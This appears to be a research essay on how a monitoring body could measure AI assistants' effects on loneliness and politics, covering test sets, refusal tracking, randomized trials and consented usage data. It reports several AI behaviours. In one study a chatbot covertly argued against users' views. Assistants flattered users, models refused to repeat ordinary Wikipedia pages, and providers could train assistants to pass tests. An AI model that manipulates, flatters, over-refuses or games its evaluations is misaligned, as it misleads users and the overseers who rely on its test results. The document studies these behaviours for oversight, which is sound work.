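Another way to express this is the effective number of independent models, for which *The Universe of Universes* (2026) gives the formula N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ], where N is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between them. Five providers with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models correlated at 0.591 when they estimated unknown quantities, so 30 of them would be equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones.

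Unequal market shares reduce variety further. ChatGPT had 76% of the time British people spent on AI tools. If one provider has that share of use and four others have 6% each, the variance is 0.59σ² even when errors are independent, and 0.92σ² when ρ is 0.8.

The formula covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every assistant leans two points towards the same party on every issue, their average answer does too, however many providers there are. A monitoring body should therefore publish the average lean as well as the correlation.

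### A standard question set

The monthly test conversations that the monitoring body uses to track new versions could also serve as a stress test if they followed a standard set of questions. The set would cover situations in which an assistant might encourage dependence or favour one political view. A tester might pose as someone who has cancelled dinner with friends to keep chatting, describe a quarrel in which the user was at fault, or ask which party has the better tax policy. Some conversations should run to dozens of turns, because some problems develop slowly. People would answer the same questions to provide a human baseline, as in the study by Cheng and colleagues that found flattery in all eleven models.

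Part of the set should stay the same so that the body can compare results over time. The rest should be secret and change each round, because providers could otherwise train their assistants to pass.

In August, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argued in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that one-off audits of AI models are no longer enough. Companies can change a model or its instructions without announcing it, and many answers vanish once the user closes the page. Nobody can find out what an assistant would have told voters last month unless someone asked it at the time. The filters and other software around a model also affect its answers, so the same model may behave differently in different products.

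Because answers vary by chance, Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. With 200 questions, 20 repeats, ten assistants and four languages, each round would take 160,000 conversations. If an assistant flatters the user half the time, 20 repeats of one question would estimate this rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Averaging over all 200 questions in one language would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points. The body could therefore detect small changes in an assistant's overall behaviour, but only large changes in its answers to a single question.

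### AI Watchman

Metaxa helped develop AI Watchman, a working system of this kind. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system tracks what models refuse to write. Every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. It tests DeepSeek in English and Chinese. The researchers use the same version of each page every time, so edits to Wikipedia cannot change the results.

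In September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics that are sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. The system also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no similar rise in GPT-5. In early September, as Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%.

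Some of these signals rest on very little data. The rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals came from just two pages. To check a similar rise in GPT-4.1, the researchers ran several pages 100 times each. The model refused one page, on anti-abortion movements, 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds. They concluded that refusals had probably increased, but they could not tell whether a policy change was the cause. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in nearly 70% of its refusals, so its overall refusal rate is a poor measure of political caution.

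Running the system weekly for a year would cost an estimated $11,180 to $14,300 in fees to the AI companies. Repeating each request 15 to 25 times would raise this to roughly $170,000 to $360,000, before staff costs. The system also needs constant attention. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases to recognise refusals. Newer models may summarise or shorten a text without openly refusing, and the published rates don't include such cases.

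### What output tests cannot show about users

These tests measure what assistants write, which may have little effect on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advice as more convincing than human advice (5.0 against 3.5), but neither changed their choices when they had an incentive to choose well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found no clear sign that the models' shared errors had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT launched. However, the forecasters were unusually skilled, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

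Other effects appear only when researchers follow people over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. People normally preferred to seek advice from friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. The effect is small, and analyzing the AI's answers alone could not have measured it.

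Even when output tests show that an assistant handles a question badly, they don't show whether a thousand people ask it each day or a million. Researchers also often test models through the interface for software developers, which may lack the filters and memory of the product that people use. AI Watchman, for example, can only approximate ChatGPT, which it does by combining the results of a GPT model with those of OpenAI's separate content filter.

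Personalised answers are the hardest problem. *Social Priors* (2026) found a modest correlation (r = 0.31) between what a model assumed about a user and how much its reply validated that user. An assistant that remembers months of conversation has far more to base its assumptions on than one talking to a new test account. Tests with new accounts might therefore suggest that voters' views will converge, while real users on each side receive answers that push them further apart.

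A monitoring body could give its test accounts invented histories, such as a lonely student's or a committed party member's, and compare the answers they get with those a blank account gets. But covering every combination of five yes-or-no traits would take 32 accounts per assistant, and none would have the memory that builds up over a year of real use.

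## Testing whether assistants caused a change

Researchers in Hamburg surveyed nearly 3,300 adults and found that people who chat with AI assistants about their lives are lonelier than people who do not (Bükow, 2025, *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*). Before issuing a warning, a monitoring body that finds this pattern needs to know whether the assistants made these people lonelier.

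### Other explanations for a correlation

Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, in which case the loneliness came first (reverse causation). People who choose to use assistants heavily may also differ from others in ways that affect loneliness, for example because more of them work from home (self-selection). Measuring use better does not solve either problem. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes a study that used language models to summarise people's chat histories. This is more reliable than asking people what they talked about, but the study could still report only correlations.

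Self-selection can affect even a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* describes an OpenAI and MIT trial in which researchers randomly assigned each participant to text or voice and to a type of conversation. These assigned conditions made no significant difference. Heavier users were lonelier, but participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot, so self-selection could explain this finding just as it could in a survey.

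Loneliness may also rise over the same years as AI use for unrelated reasons, such as higher rents or a decline in local clubs. Random assignment deals with all of these problems because, on average, both groups have the same personalities and live through the same events.

An experiment that blocks only one assistant can underestimate the effect of giving up all assistants, because participants may switch to another. Suppose giving up all assistants would reduce loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, but an experiment blocks only ChatGPT and four in five participants switch to Gemini. If Gemini has the same effect on loneliness as ChatGPT, the experiment will measure a reduction of only 0.02 standard deviations.

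Effects on non-users are even harder to measure. If a man asks an assistant for recipes instead of phoning his sister, she loses the call too. Suppose loneliness rises by two points among users and by one point among their friends and relatives who do not use AI. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of only one point and miss the harm to non-users.

### Two weeks without assistants

The most direct test is to pay people to stop using AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States and randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days. The other 319 gave them up for one day, so that both groups had a similar experience of the study. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites to stop participants from switching to another provider.

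Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. For a person of average loneliness, this is equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16. The reported p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the first difference and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second, so the effect may not have grown.

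The 14-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. The difference in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it grew over the fortnight. Working time, mood and general well-being did not change detectably. In 7.7% of written answers, people in the 14-day group described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. In 42.3%, they reported little or no change in their social lives.

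These participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. A classifier that searched transcripts for signs of companionship would therefore have missed most of the use that may have displaced human contact.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. That group also earned $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 in the other group. The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. When a study is small for the effect it measures, a statistically significant result tends to be an overestimate.

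Dropout is a bigger concern. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey of the intervention, compared with 74% in the one-day group. If loneliness had fallen by half a standard deviation more among the extra people who left the one-day group than among those who stayed, dropout would account for about 0.07 standard deviations of the difference at that point. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting to allow for dropout, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics they had measured.

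The sample also left out anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the most dependent users. Of the people in the 14-day group who finished, 81% complied fully. The researchers could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but relied on participants to report whether they used other assistants on their phones.

People who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, although one would expect them to if time with assistants crowds out time with friends. People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer did benefit more. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. A monitoring body that relied on self-reports would have reached a different conclusion about whether the habit had changed than one that relied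 on these records.

### Trials of emotional use

Earlier experiments asked people to talk to a chatbot instead of giving one up. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a smaller effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. Another experiment had people talk to the empathetic chatbot every day for a week, again with good results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), the paper behind these findings, reports dropout of 23% in one chatbot group and 14% in its control group. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the results would overstate its benefits.

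Later trials lasted longer and had less favourable results. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment at a Canadian university in which students chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another first-year student they did not know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Talking to Sam reduced negative mood compared with journaling, but only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end.

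In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The group asked to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample as 12,365 people and reports that participants still found the conversations pleasant.

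The French researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out competing predictions in advance. Conversations with AI might help people reflect, or might encourage them to dwell on their problems. AI might also strengthen people's relationships or replace some of their human contact. The results fit the more pessimistic prediction in each case. However, the researchers designed the trial to detect effects as small as 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant harm could still be slight. The trial also measured the effects of prescribing personal conversations to people who might never have chosen them.

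These findings conflict less than they seem to. A conversation may cheer someone up for an hour and still take the place of a dinner with friends. In the Canadian trial, students had better moods but were no less lonely. A provider that surveys users at the end of a chat will therefore probably get more favorable results than one that surveys them a month later.

Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a comparison group, a fall in loneliness is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because people who join such a programme at a low point often improve anyway. But a chatbot may plausibly help an isolated 80-year-old more than a student surrounded by potential friends.

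The French and Stanford-led trials are the most useful to a monitoring body because both covered use of any assistant. One added AI conversations and found more loneliness, and the other removed AI and found less. Participants in both trials knew what they had been asked to do, so their expectations could have influenced both results. Dropout or an unusual sample is less likely to have biased two such different studies toward the same conclusion.

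### Testing one feature

If assistants cause harm, regulators and providers will want to know which feature is responsible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested one such feature, flattery, in a three-week trial. People with the flattering version became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Yet when offered a choice, most people preferred that version because it made them feel most understood. A provider that tests new features by asking which version users like best could therefore select the more harmful one.

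Providers can run such trials on a scale that outsiders can't match. A company could turn on memory for a random half of its new users, then survey both halves three months later about sleep and failed attempts to cut down on their use of the assistant. Outsiders can build their own chatbot for an experiment, but participants may not use it the way they would use ChatGPT or Claude.

A feature trial cannot reveal harms that both versions cause. And if users who lose a feature move to a competitor that still has it, the trial will understate the feature's effect, so the survey should ask about every assistant people use.

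### Launches, outages and bans

Researchers can sometimes use a comparison that nobody planned. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* cites a precedent by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived.

Suppose a provider launches a companion mode in one region in March and in another in September. Between March and August, the share of adults who are often lonely rises from 20% to 23% in the first region and from 20% to 22% in the second. The estimated effect is:

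(23 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 1 percentage point

This calculation, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects both regions equally. It gives a wrong estimate if the regions' trends already differed before the launch, for instance because the provider launched first where demand for companionship was growing fastest. Choosing the order of launches at random would avoid this, with little burden on the provider.

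The release of ChatGPT itself is harder to study because it happened almost everywhere at once. Metaxa and Engler cite an analysis of Reddit's largest political forum, which found that ideological divisions increased after the release while toxicity and affective polarization fell. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about three weeks after the American midterm elections, when political arguments might have cooled anyway. Some users may also have started drafting their posts with ChatGPT, which could make the forum more polite even if users were just as hostile.

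Outages avoid some of these problems because they begin without warning and are unrelated to users' moods. They usually last only hours, which is long enough to see whether people message their friends more but too short to affect loneliness. Bans can last longer. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the Italian data-protection authority. During a similar ban today, people could switch to many other assistants, so researchers would need other providers' figures to tell whether people had switched or stopped using AI.

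### Following the same people for years

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show the effects of years of use. To measure those effects, researchers need a cohort, a group of people they survey repeatedly. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggested that lonely people seek company from chatbots and that doing so may make them lonelier. If both are true, a one-time survey would overstate how much loneliness chatbots cause.

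Knowing which change came first helps to rule out reverse causation, but the earlier change may not have caused the later one. Someone whose marriage is failing may start confiding in a chatbot in March and become lonely after the separation in June. The chatbot use came first, but the separation caused the loneliness.

Cohorts would be more informative if participants let researchers link their survey answers to their usage records. OpenAI has done something similar for ChatGPT, combining an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions with user surveys, according to MIT Media Lab. A monitoring body would need records from every assistant a participant uses.

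| Design | Comparison | What it needs from providers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | People assigned to stop and people who carry on | Nothing essential, though usage records can confirm who stopped | Excludes people unwilling to stop |
| Added use | People assigned to use AI more and people who carry on | Nothing essential | Assigned use may differ from chosen use |
| Feature trial | Users of two versions of a product | Random assignment within the product and a way to survey users | Users may switch to competitors |
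| Staggered launch | Places that get a feature earlier and later | Launch dates and amount of use by region | Places may already be on different trends |
| Outage or ban | Affected and unaffected places or times | Exact times, places and use of rival assistants | Often too short |
| Cohort | The same people over several years | Usage records linked to survey answers, with consent | Life events can change both use and outcomes |

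A monitoring body could start with abstention trials and cohort studies, since outsiders can run both without providers' cooperation. It would need that cooperation to find out which features cause a harm.

### Persuasion in experiments

Experiments on political persuasion have produced very different results, largely because they exposed people to different kinds of conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 text conversations. Champion debaters shifted participants' views on British policy issues by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI also increased donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of each £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

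The advantage seems to come from how much information AI provides. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to messages of human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved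 opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The two studies are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss a chosen issue, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI instructed to change their minds. Most people who ask an assistant for a recipe or help with an email never have such a conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument.

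Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps, in which people must first receive a message and then accept it. The average change in a population is therefore:

Average change = share of people who receive the message × average change among those people

If one voter in 20 had the conversation that produced a 21-point shift, the average across all voters would move by about 1 point, the same as if every voter had spent eight weeks with the covert chatbot.

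Effects also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after four and a half months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

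An assistant's ordinary political lean may have even less influence than deliberate persuasion. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side changed people's views, but the same models giving information as usual had no detectable effect. The result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers decided in advance would matter. This is fairly reassuring about the shared lean other researchers have found in chatbots' default answers, though years of such answers could have a different effect.

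Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world. If campaigns were routinely moving voters by 13 points, someone would probably have noticed. A one-point shift would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary changes in opinion, so the lack of evidence is only weak evidence against effects of that size.

### Why persuasion is not the same as polarization

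Even a strong, lasting effect on individuals could increase a country's polarization, reduce it or leave it unchanged. In the earlier tax example, the left averaged 3 and the right 7. If assistants moved every voter by half a point, the gap between those averages could grow to 5, shrink to 3 or stay at 4, depending on which way each side moved.

| Direction of the change | Left average | Right average | Gap |
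|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 3.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Everyone moves towards the other side | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Everyone moves to the right | 3.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Everyone moves further towards their own side | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The covert chatbot always argued against people's existing views, so it would have tended to narrow the gap if it had worked well. Testing whether assistants widen the gap requires versions that agree with each user. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations designed to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but conversations designed to strengthen their views had no comparable effect. This counts against the idea that agreeable assistants harden opinions, although people might become more hostile to the other party without becoming surer of their own views.

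Changes in opinion may not lead to changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found sizable effects on political behaviour, but they note that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. A monitoring body that wants to know about turnout, donations or votes will have to measure them directly.

### How small effects can add up

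An effect too small for any individual to notice can still matter across a population. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve, and the 2.3% of people who score more than two standard deviations above the average count as severely lonely. If assistants raise everyone's score by 0.10 standard deviations, the share above that threshold rises to 2.9%, or about 600,000 more people among 100 million users. This calculation assumes that the effect is the same for everyone and does not fade, but the deactivation experiment did not establish either assumption.

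Small political effects add up only if they favor the same side. If assistants moved one voter in 100 from the winning side to the losing side, they would reverse a 50.5% to 49.5% result, but moving equal numbers in each direction would leave it unchanged.

Social effects can also be larger than the sum of individual ones. In the deactivation experiment, most participants' friends presumably kept using AI. If a whole school or town used it less, people might find company more easily, and each person's change would reinforce the others'. The social effect could also be smaller than the sum, because someone who gives up an assistant may take up friends' time with questions it would have answered.

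Testing this requires random assignment of whole groups, which takes a much larger sample because people in the same group resemble each other. The sample must grow by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people surveyed in each group, and ICC (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in loneliness that lies between groups. A trial that assigned individuals and measured each person once would need about 1,600 people per arm to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. With 200 pupils per school and an ICC of 0.02, the factor is about 5, so a trial that assigned whole schools would need about 8,000 pupils, or 40 schools, per arm. Surveying all pupils, including those who do not use AI, would show whether the effects had spread to non-users.

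## Data that can be gathered without the companies' help

The deactivation experiment showed that people's reports of how much they use AI can differ from their usage records, so a monitoring body needs both surveys and usage records. Providers hold the fullest records, but outsiders can collect some on their own.

They can also use these records to check what companies publish. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent reports from two AI companies omit any mention of erotic or pornographic content.

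### Free chatbots and donated histories

WildChat is a public collection of more than four million conversations. The Allen Institute for AI gathered them by offering free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to collect and release what users typed, which users gave twice. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, so the users were probably more technical than most people. They also knew that strangers might read their conversations.

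WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, which a whole office may share. To remove shared networks, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) dropped addresses that had more than 161 conversations or were linked to more than three countries, states or languages. This removed about 0.2% of addresses but a fifth of the conversations. A dependent user who started five conversations a day would pass the conversation limit in just over a month and be excluded from the analysis.

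Data donation, in which users give researchers their own conversation records, captures heavy use much better. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had them request and upload their histories. The researchers paid donors $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for a survey and other files. They did not collect the file containing names and phone numbers, and will delete the data within three years of the project's end.

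Donors had written most of these messages before they heard of the study, so they had little reason to censor themselves. The histories are also long enough to show how the same people's use of ChatGPT changed. Donors had been active for 714 days on average, while about 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. For example, the share of conversations in which donors followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions for how to continue the conversation rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

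The study included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so it excluded casual users. Of the 300 donors, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. Half lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally does not apply, so the method also depends on OpenAI letting users outside Europe download their data.

Researchers may be able to use only a fraction of the transcripts that companion-app users donate. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts. After excluding very short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, the researchers kept 47 of 57 transcripts from Replika but only 98 of 496 from Character.AI.

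Larger collections use standing panels or data firms. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), the firm Measure Protocol paid people who chose to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories, then passed the histories to the researchers without names or other direct identifiers. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared a year of ChatGPT conversations. Donors to any of these projects can consent only for themselves, but their chats may describe a spouse's illness or a friend's divorce.

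### Publicly shared links

Most major assistants let users publish a conversation as a web page. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for the addresses of these published conversations. It collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025.

These users chose to make their conversations public, but nobody asked them about using the conversations for research. A university ethics board approved the project, which used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. *sharetrawl*, a larger collection that builds on ShareChat, had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms by September 2026. Its maintainers approve each access request by hand and delete conversations when the people in them ask, but most of those people don't know that their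 conversations are in the collection.

The maintainers warn that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". A comparison with OpenAI's figures supports this. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data in which practical advice made up 28.1% of requests and writing 21%. In ShareChat, they made up 8.4% and 10.1%. Differences in categories, dates and platforms may explain some of the gap, but people also have little reason to publish a reworded email.

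The mix of platforms in a dataset depends on which links researchers can find. Grok accounts for 10% of the conversations in ShareChat but 33% of those in sharetrawl. The sharetrawl classifier flagged 10.4% of Grok conversations as harmful and 4.1% of the rest. At those rates, raising Grok's share from 10% to 33% would increase the overall percentage flagged from 4.7% to 6.2%, even if no assistant had changed.

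### Browser panels

A browser extension can record one person's use of several assistants. The University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University ask volunteers for *Join the study* to install one for ten days and answer two short surveys. The extension logs their browsing and copies the pages they see on Google, ChatGPT and Gemini. Carnegie Mellon University's *PrompTutor* covers ten AI platforms and lets users pause collection or request deletion.

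Recording use through a browser extension is the closest outsiders can come to measuring a person's total use of AI assistants. Someone who spends 45 minutes a day with each of four assistants would appear as one person with three hours of use, if all of it took place in that browser. An extension on a laptop would miss assistant use on a phone, and many employees cannot install extensions on their work computers.

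Researchers who build such tools may also break a provider's terms of service. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, wants lawmakers to protect researchers whose tools have the user's approval but not the company's (CDT, 2024).

Survey companies can make browser panels resemble the population. For *Exposed* (2025), a study of online privacy, the polling company YouGov drew a random target sample from a representative list, invited panel members similar to the people in that sample, and replaced those who did not respond with others like them. The final group closely resembled American adults in age, gender, race, education and region, but everyone in it had agreed to let a company track their browsing.

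Commercial panels are often larger, but their owners design them for marketing. Fishkin (2026), in *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer*, used data from people who had connected their ChatGPT accounts to a data company, and excluded 131 heavy users. Excluding them may make sense for a marketer interested in typical customers, but a monitoring body would want to study them closely. MFour advertises a panel that links ChatGPT conversations to location and purchases. Researchers could use such data to check whether heavy users leave home less, but collecting it would intrude considerably on those users' privacy.

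Measuring web traffic requires much less personal detail. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb to compare countries and demographic groups. Traffic can show that use is growing, but not what people use the chatbots for, such as finding recipes or companionship.

### Services that route requests to many models

OpenRouter passes requests from developers and other users to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed its records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They could see which model handled each request, when, and how long the text was, but not the text itself.

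OpenRouter's software classified about 0.25% of requests by topic, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. Customers who agree to this get a discount. But if the customer is an app developer, the people who type the messages may never have heard of OpenRouter.

The study found that creative role-play, which it grouped with adult content, was unusually popular. It also covers models with openly available weights, which handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Data on role-play and these models are useful to a monitoring body because large providers' reports may leave them out.

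OpenRouter's data probably does not represent how the general public uses AI, although Aubakirova and colleagues call it a representative lens on large-scale use, because people who open the ChatGPT or Gemini app do not go through OpenRouter. Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use AI, since one automated program can use more tokens than thousands of people. Location is approximate because it comes from the billing address, which may be a company's head office.

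### The AI Observatory

The AI Observatory, a public platform led by Reuel and Shayne Longpre, combines seven existing datasets of conversations collected with users' consent. It contains 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 users, with 85,633 prompts, each with its reply. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and involve 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

The platform applies the same analysis to conversations from competing products, which no company's report does. According to Guo, those reports tended to miss differences between models, and even within one model. But combining seven datasets does not cancel their biases, since all seven could lack the same kinds of people.

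The Observatory is also small for studying rare harms. At the rate found in the Claude study described earlier (0.076%), it would contain about 19 conversations with a severe risk of distorted beliefs, spread over three years and 52 models. It is much better suited to checking companies' claims about common uses.

### How much people talk about politics

Estimates of how often people discuss politics with AI assistants vary widely between data sources. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to classify users' messages in 4.3 million conversations. Political messages appeared in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat (which comes from a website where people compare models) and 18.7% in ShareChat. Rutgers University found that 7.8% of its panel's conversations involved politics, government or law.

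Zu cautions against treating any of the three percentages as an estimate for all users. WildChat's figure for North America is 2.3%, less than a third of the Rutgers figure for the United States, even though the populations are similar. The Rutgers data are more recent, and the panel may hold longer conversations. In WildChat, the political share rises from 2.6% of conversations with one user message to 12.4% of those with eleven or more.

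Estimates also depend on the method of counting. Rutgers found that health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but a classifier that checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support, flagged 22%. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which compares ShareChat with WildChat, warns that any contrast between the two datasets also reflects differences in geography, model versions and how each dataset stores replies.

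The sources agree better on what people want from these conversations. In Zu's data, people sought information or an explanation in 64.7% of political messages and offered opinions or arguments in only 9.4%. At Rutgers, 53% of political conversations were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. In WildChat, users took a stance in only 8.2% of political conversations, or about 0.3% of all conversations, which is far too few to track polarization.

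A biased source such as WildChat can still reveal a sudden change. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, political conversations in the United States became more opinionated and emotional, while those elsewhere showed no comparable shift. But most WildChat users appear only once, so the data cannot show whether individual users changed or different people began using it.

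### What weighting can correct

Suppose half of a country's assistant users are under 40. Of these younger users, 12% talk to an assistant for company every day, compared with 4% of older users, so the true share is 8%. Younger people are more willing to donate their histories, and a sample of 1,000 donors contains 800 of them. If willingness depends only on age, 96 younger donors and 8 older ones will be daily companion users, or 10.4% of the sample. An analyst can correct this by giving each donor a weight:

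Weight = age group's share of the population ÷ age group's share of the sample

Each younger donor counts as 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 of a person, and each older donor as 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted share is (96 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000 = 8%, which is correct.

Now suppose that, in both age groups, daily companion users are half as willing to donate as everyone else, perhaps because they are embarrassed.

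| | Companion users among 800 younger donors | Companion users among 200 older donors | Unweighted share | Weighted share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness depends only on age | 96 | 8 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Companion users are also half as willing | 51 | 4 | 5.5% | 4.2% | 8.0% |

In the second case, weighting makes the estimate worse because it removes only the surplus of young donors, which had partly offset the shortage of companion users. The analyst could not detect this from the donated records.

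The bias distorts trends less if it stays constant. If the true share doubled to 16%, the weighted estimate would roughly double too. But a widely reported leak of private chats could make companion users even less willing to donate, and the estimate would then fall even if nobody had changed their habits.

A monitoring body could partly measure how data donors differ from the wider population by recruiting them from its population survey. It would ask all respondents about companionship use and failed attempts to cut down, then invite them to donate. If 8% of all respondents but only 4% of donors reported daily companion use, the analyst could weight for that difference as well. No weighting can account for people who also refuse the survey. Asking people whether they would donate in principle is a weaker test, because what they say about privacy may not match what they do. *Understanding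 Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues) found a stark disconnect between concerns and behaviour among 300 American ChatGPT users.

### Which questions need provider records

Outside data can show what people commonly do with assistants and how donors' use changes over the years. Browser panels can show how volunteers divide their time among providers, which no single company can measure. Large panels can also find some uncommon behaviour. The Rutgers University figures cover 65,689 adults. If all of them used ChatGPT in a given week, about 99 would show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%. That is enough for a rough overall estimate, but not for separate estimates by age and main purpose.

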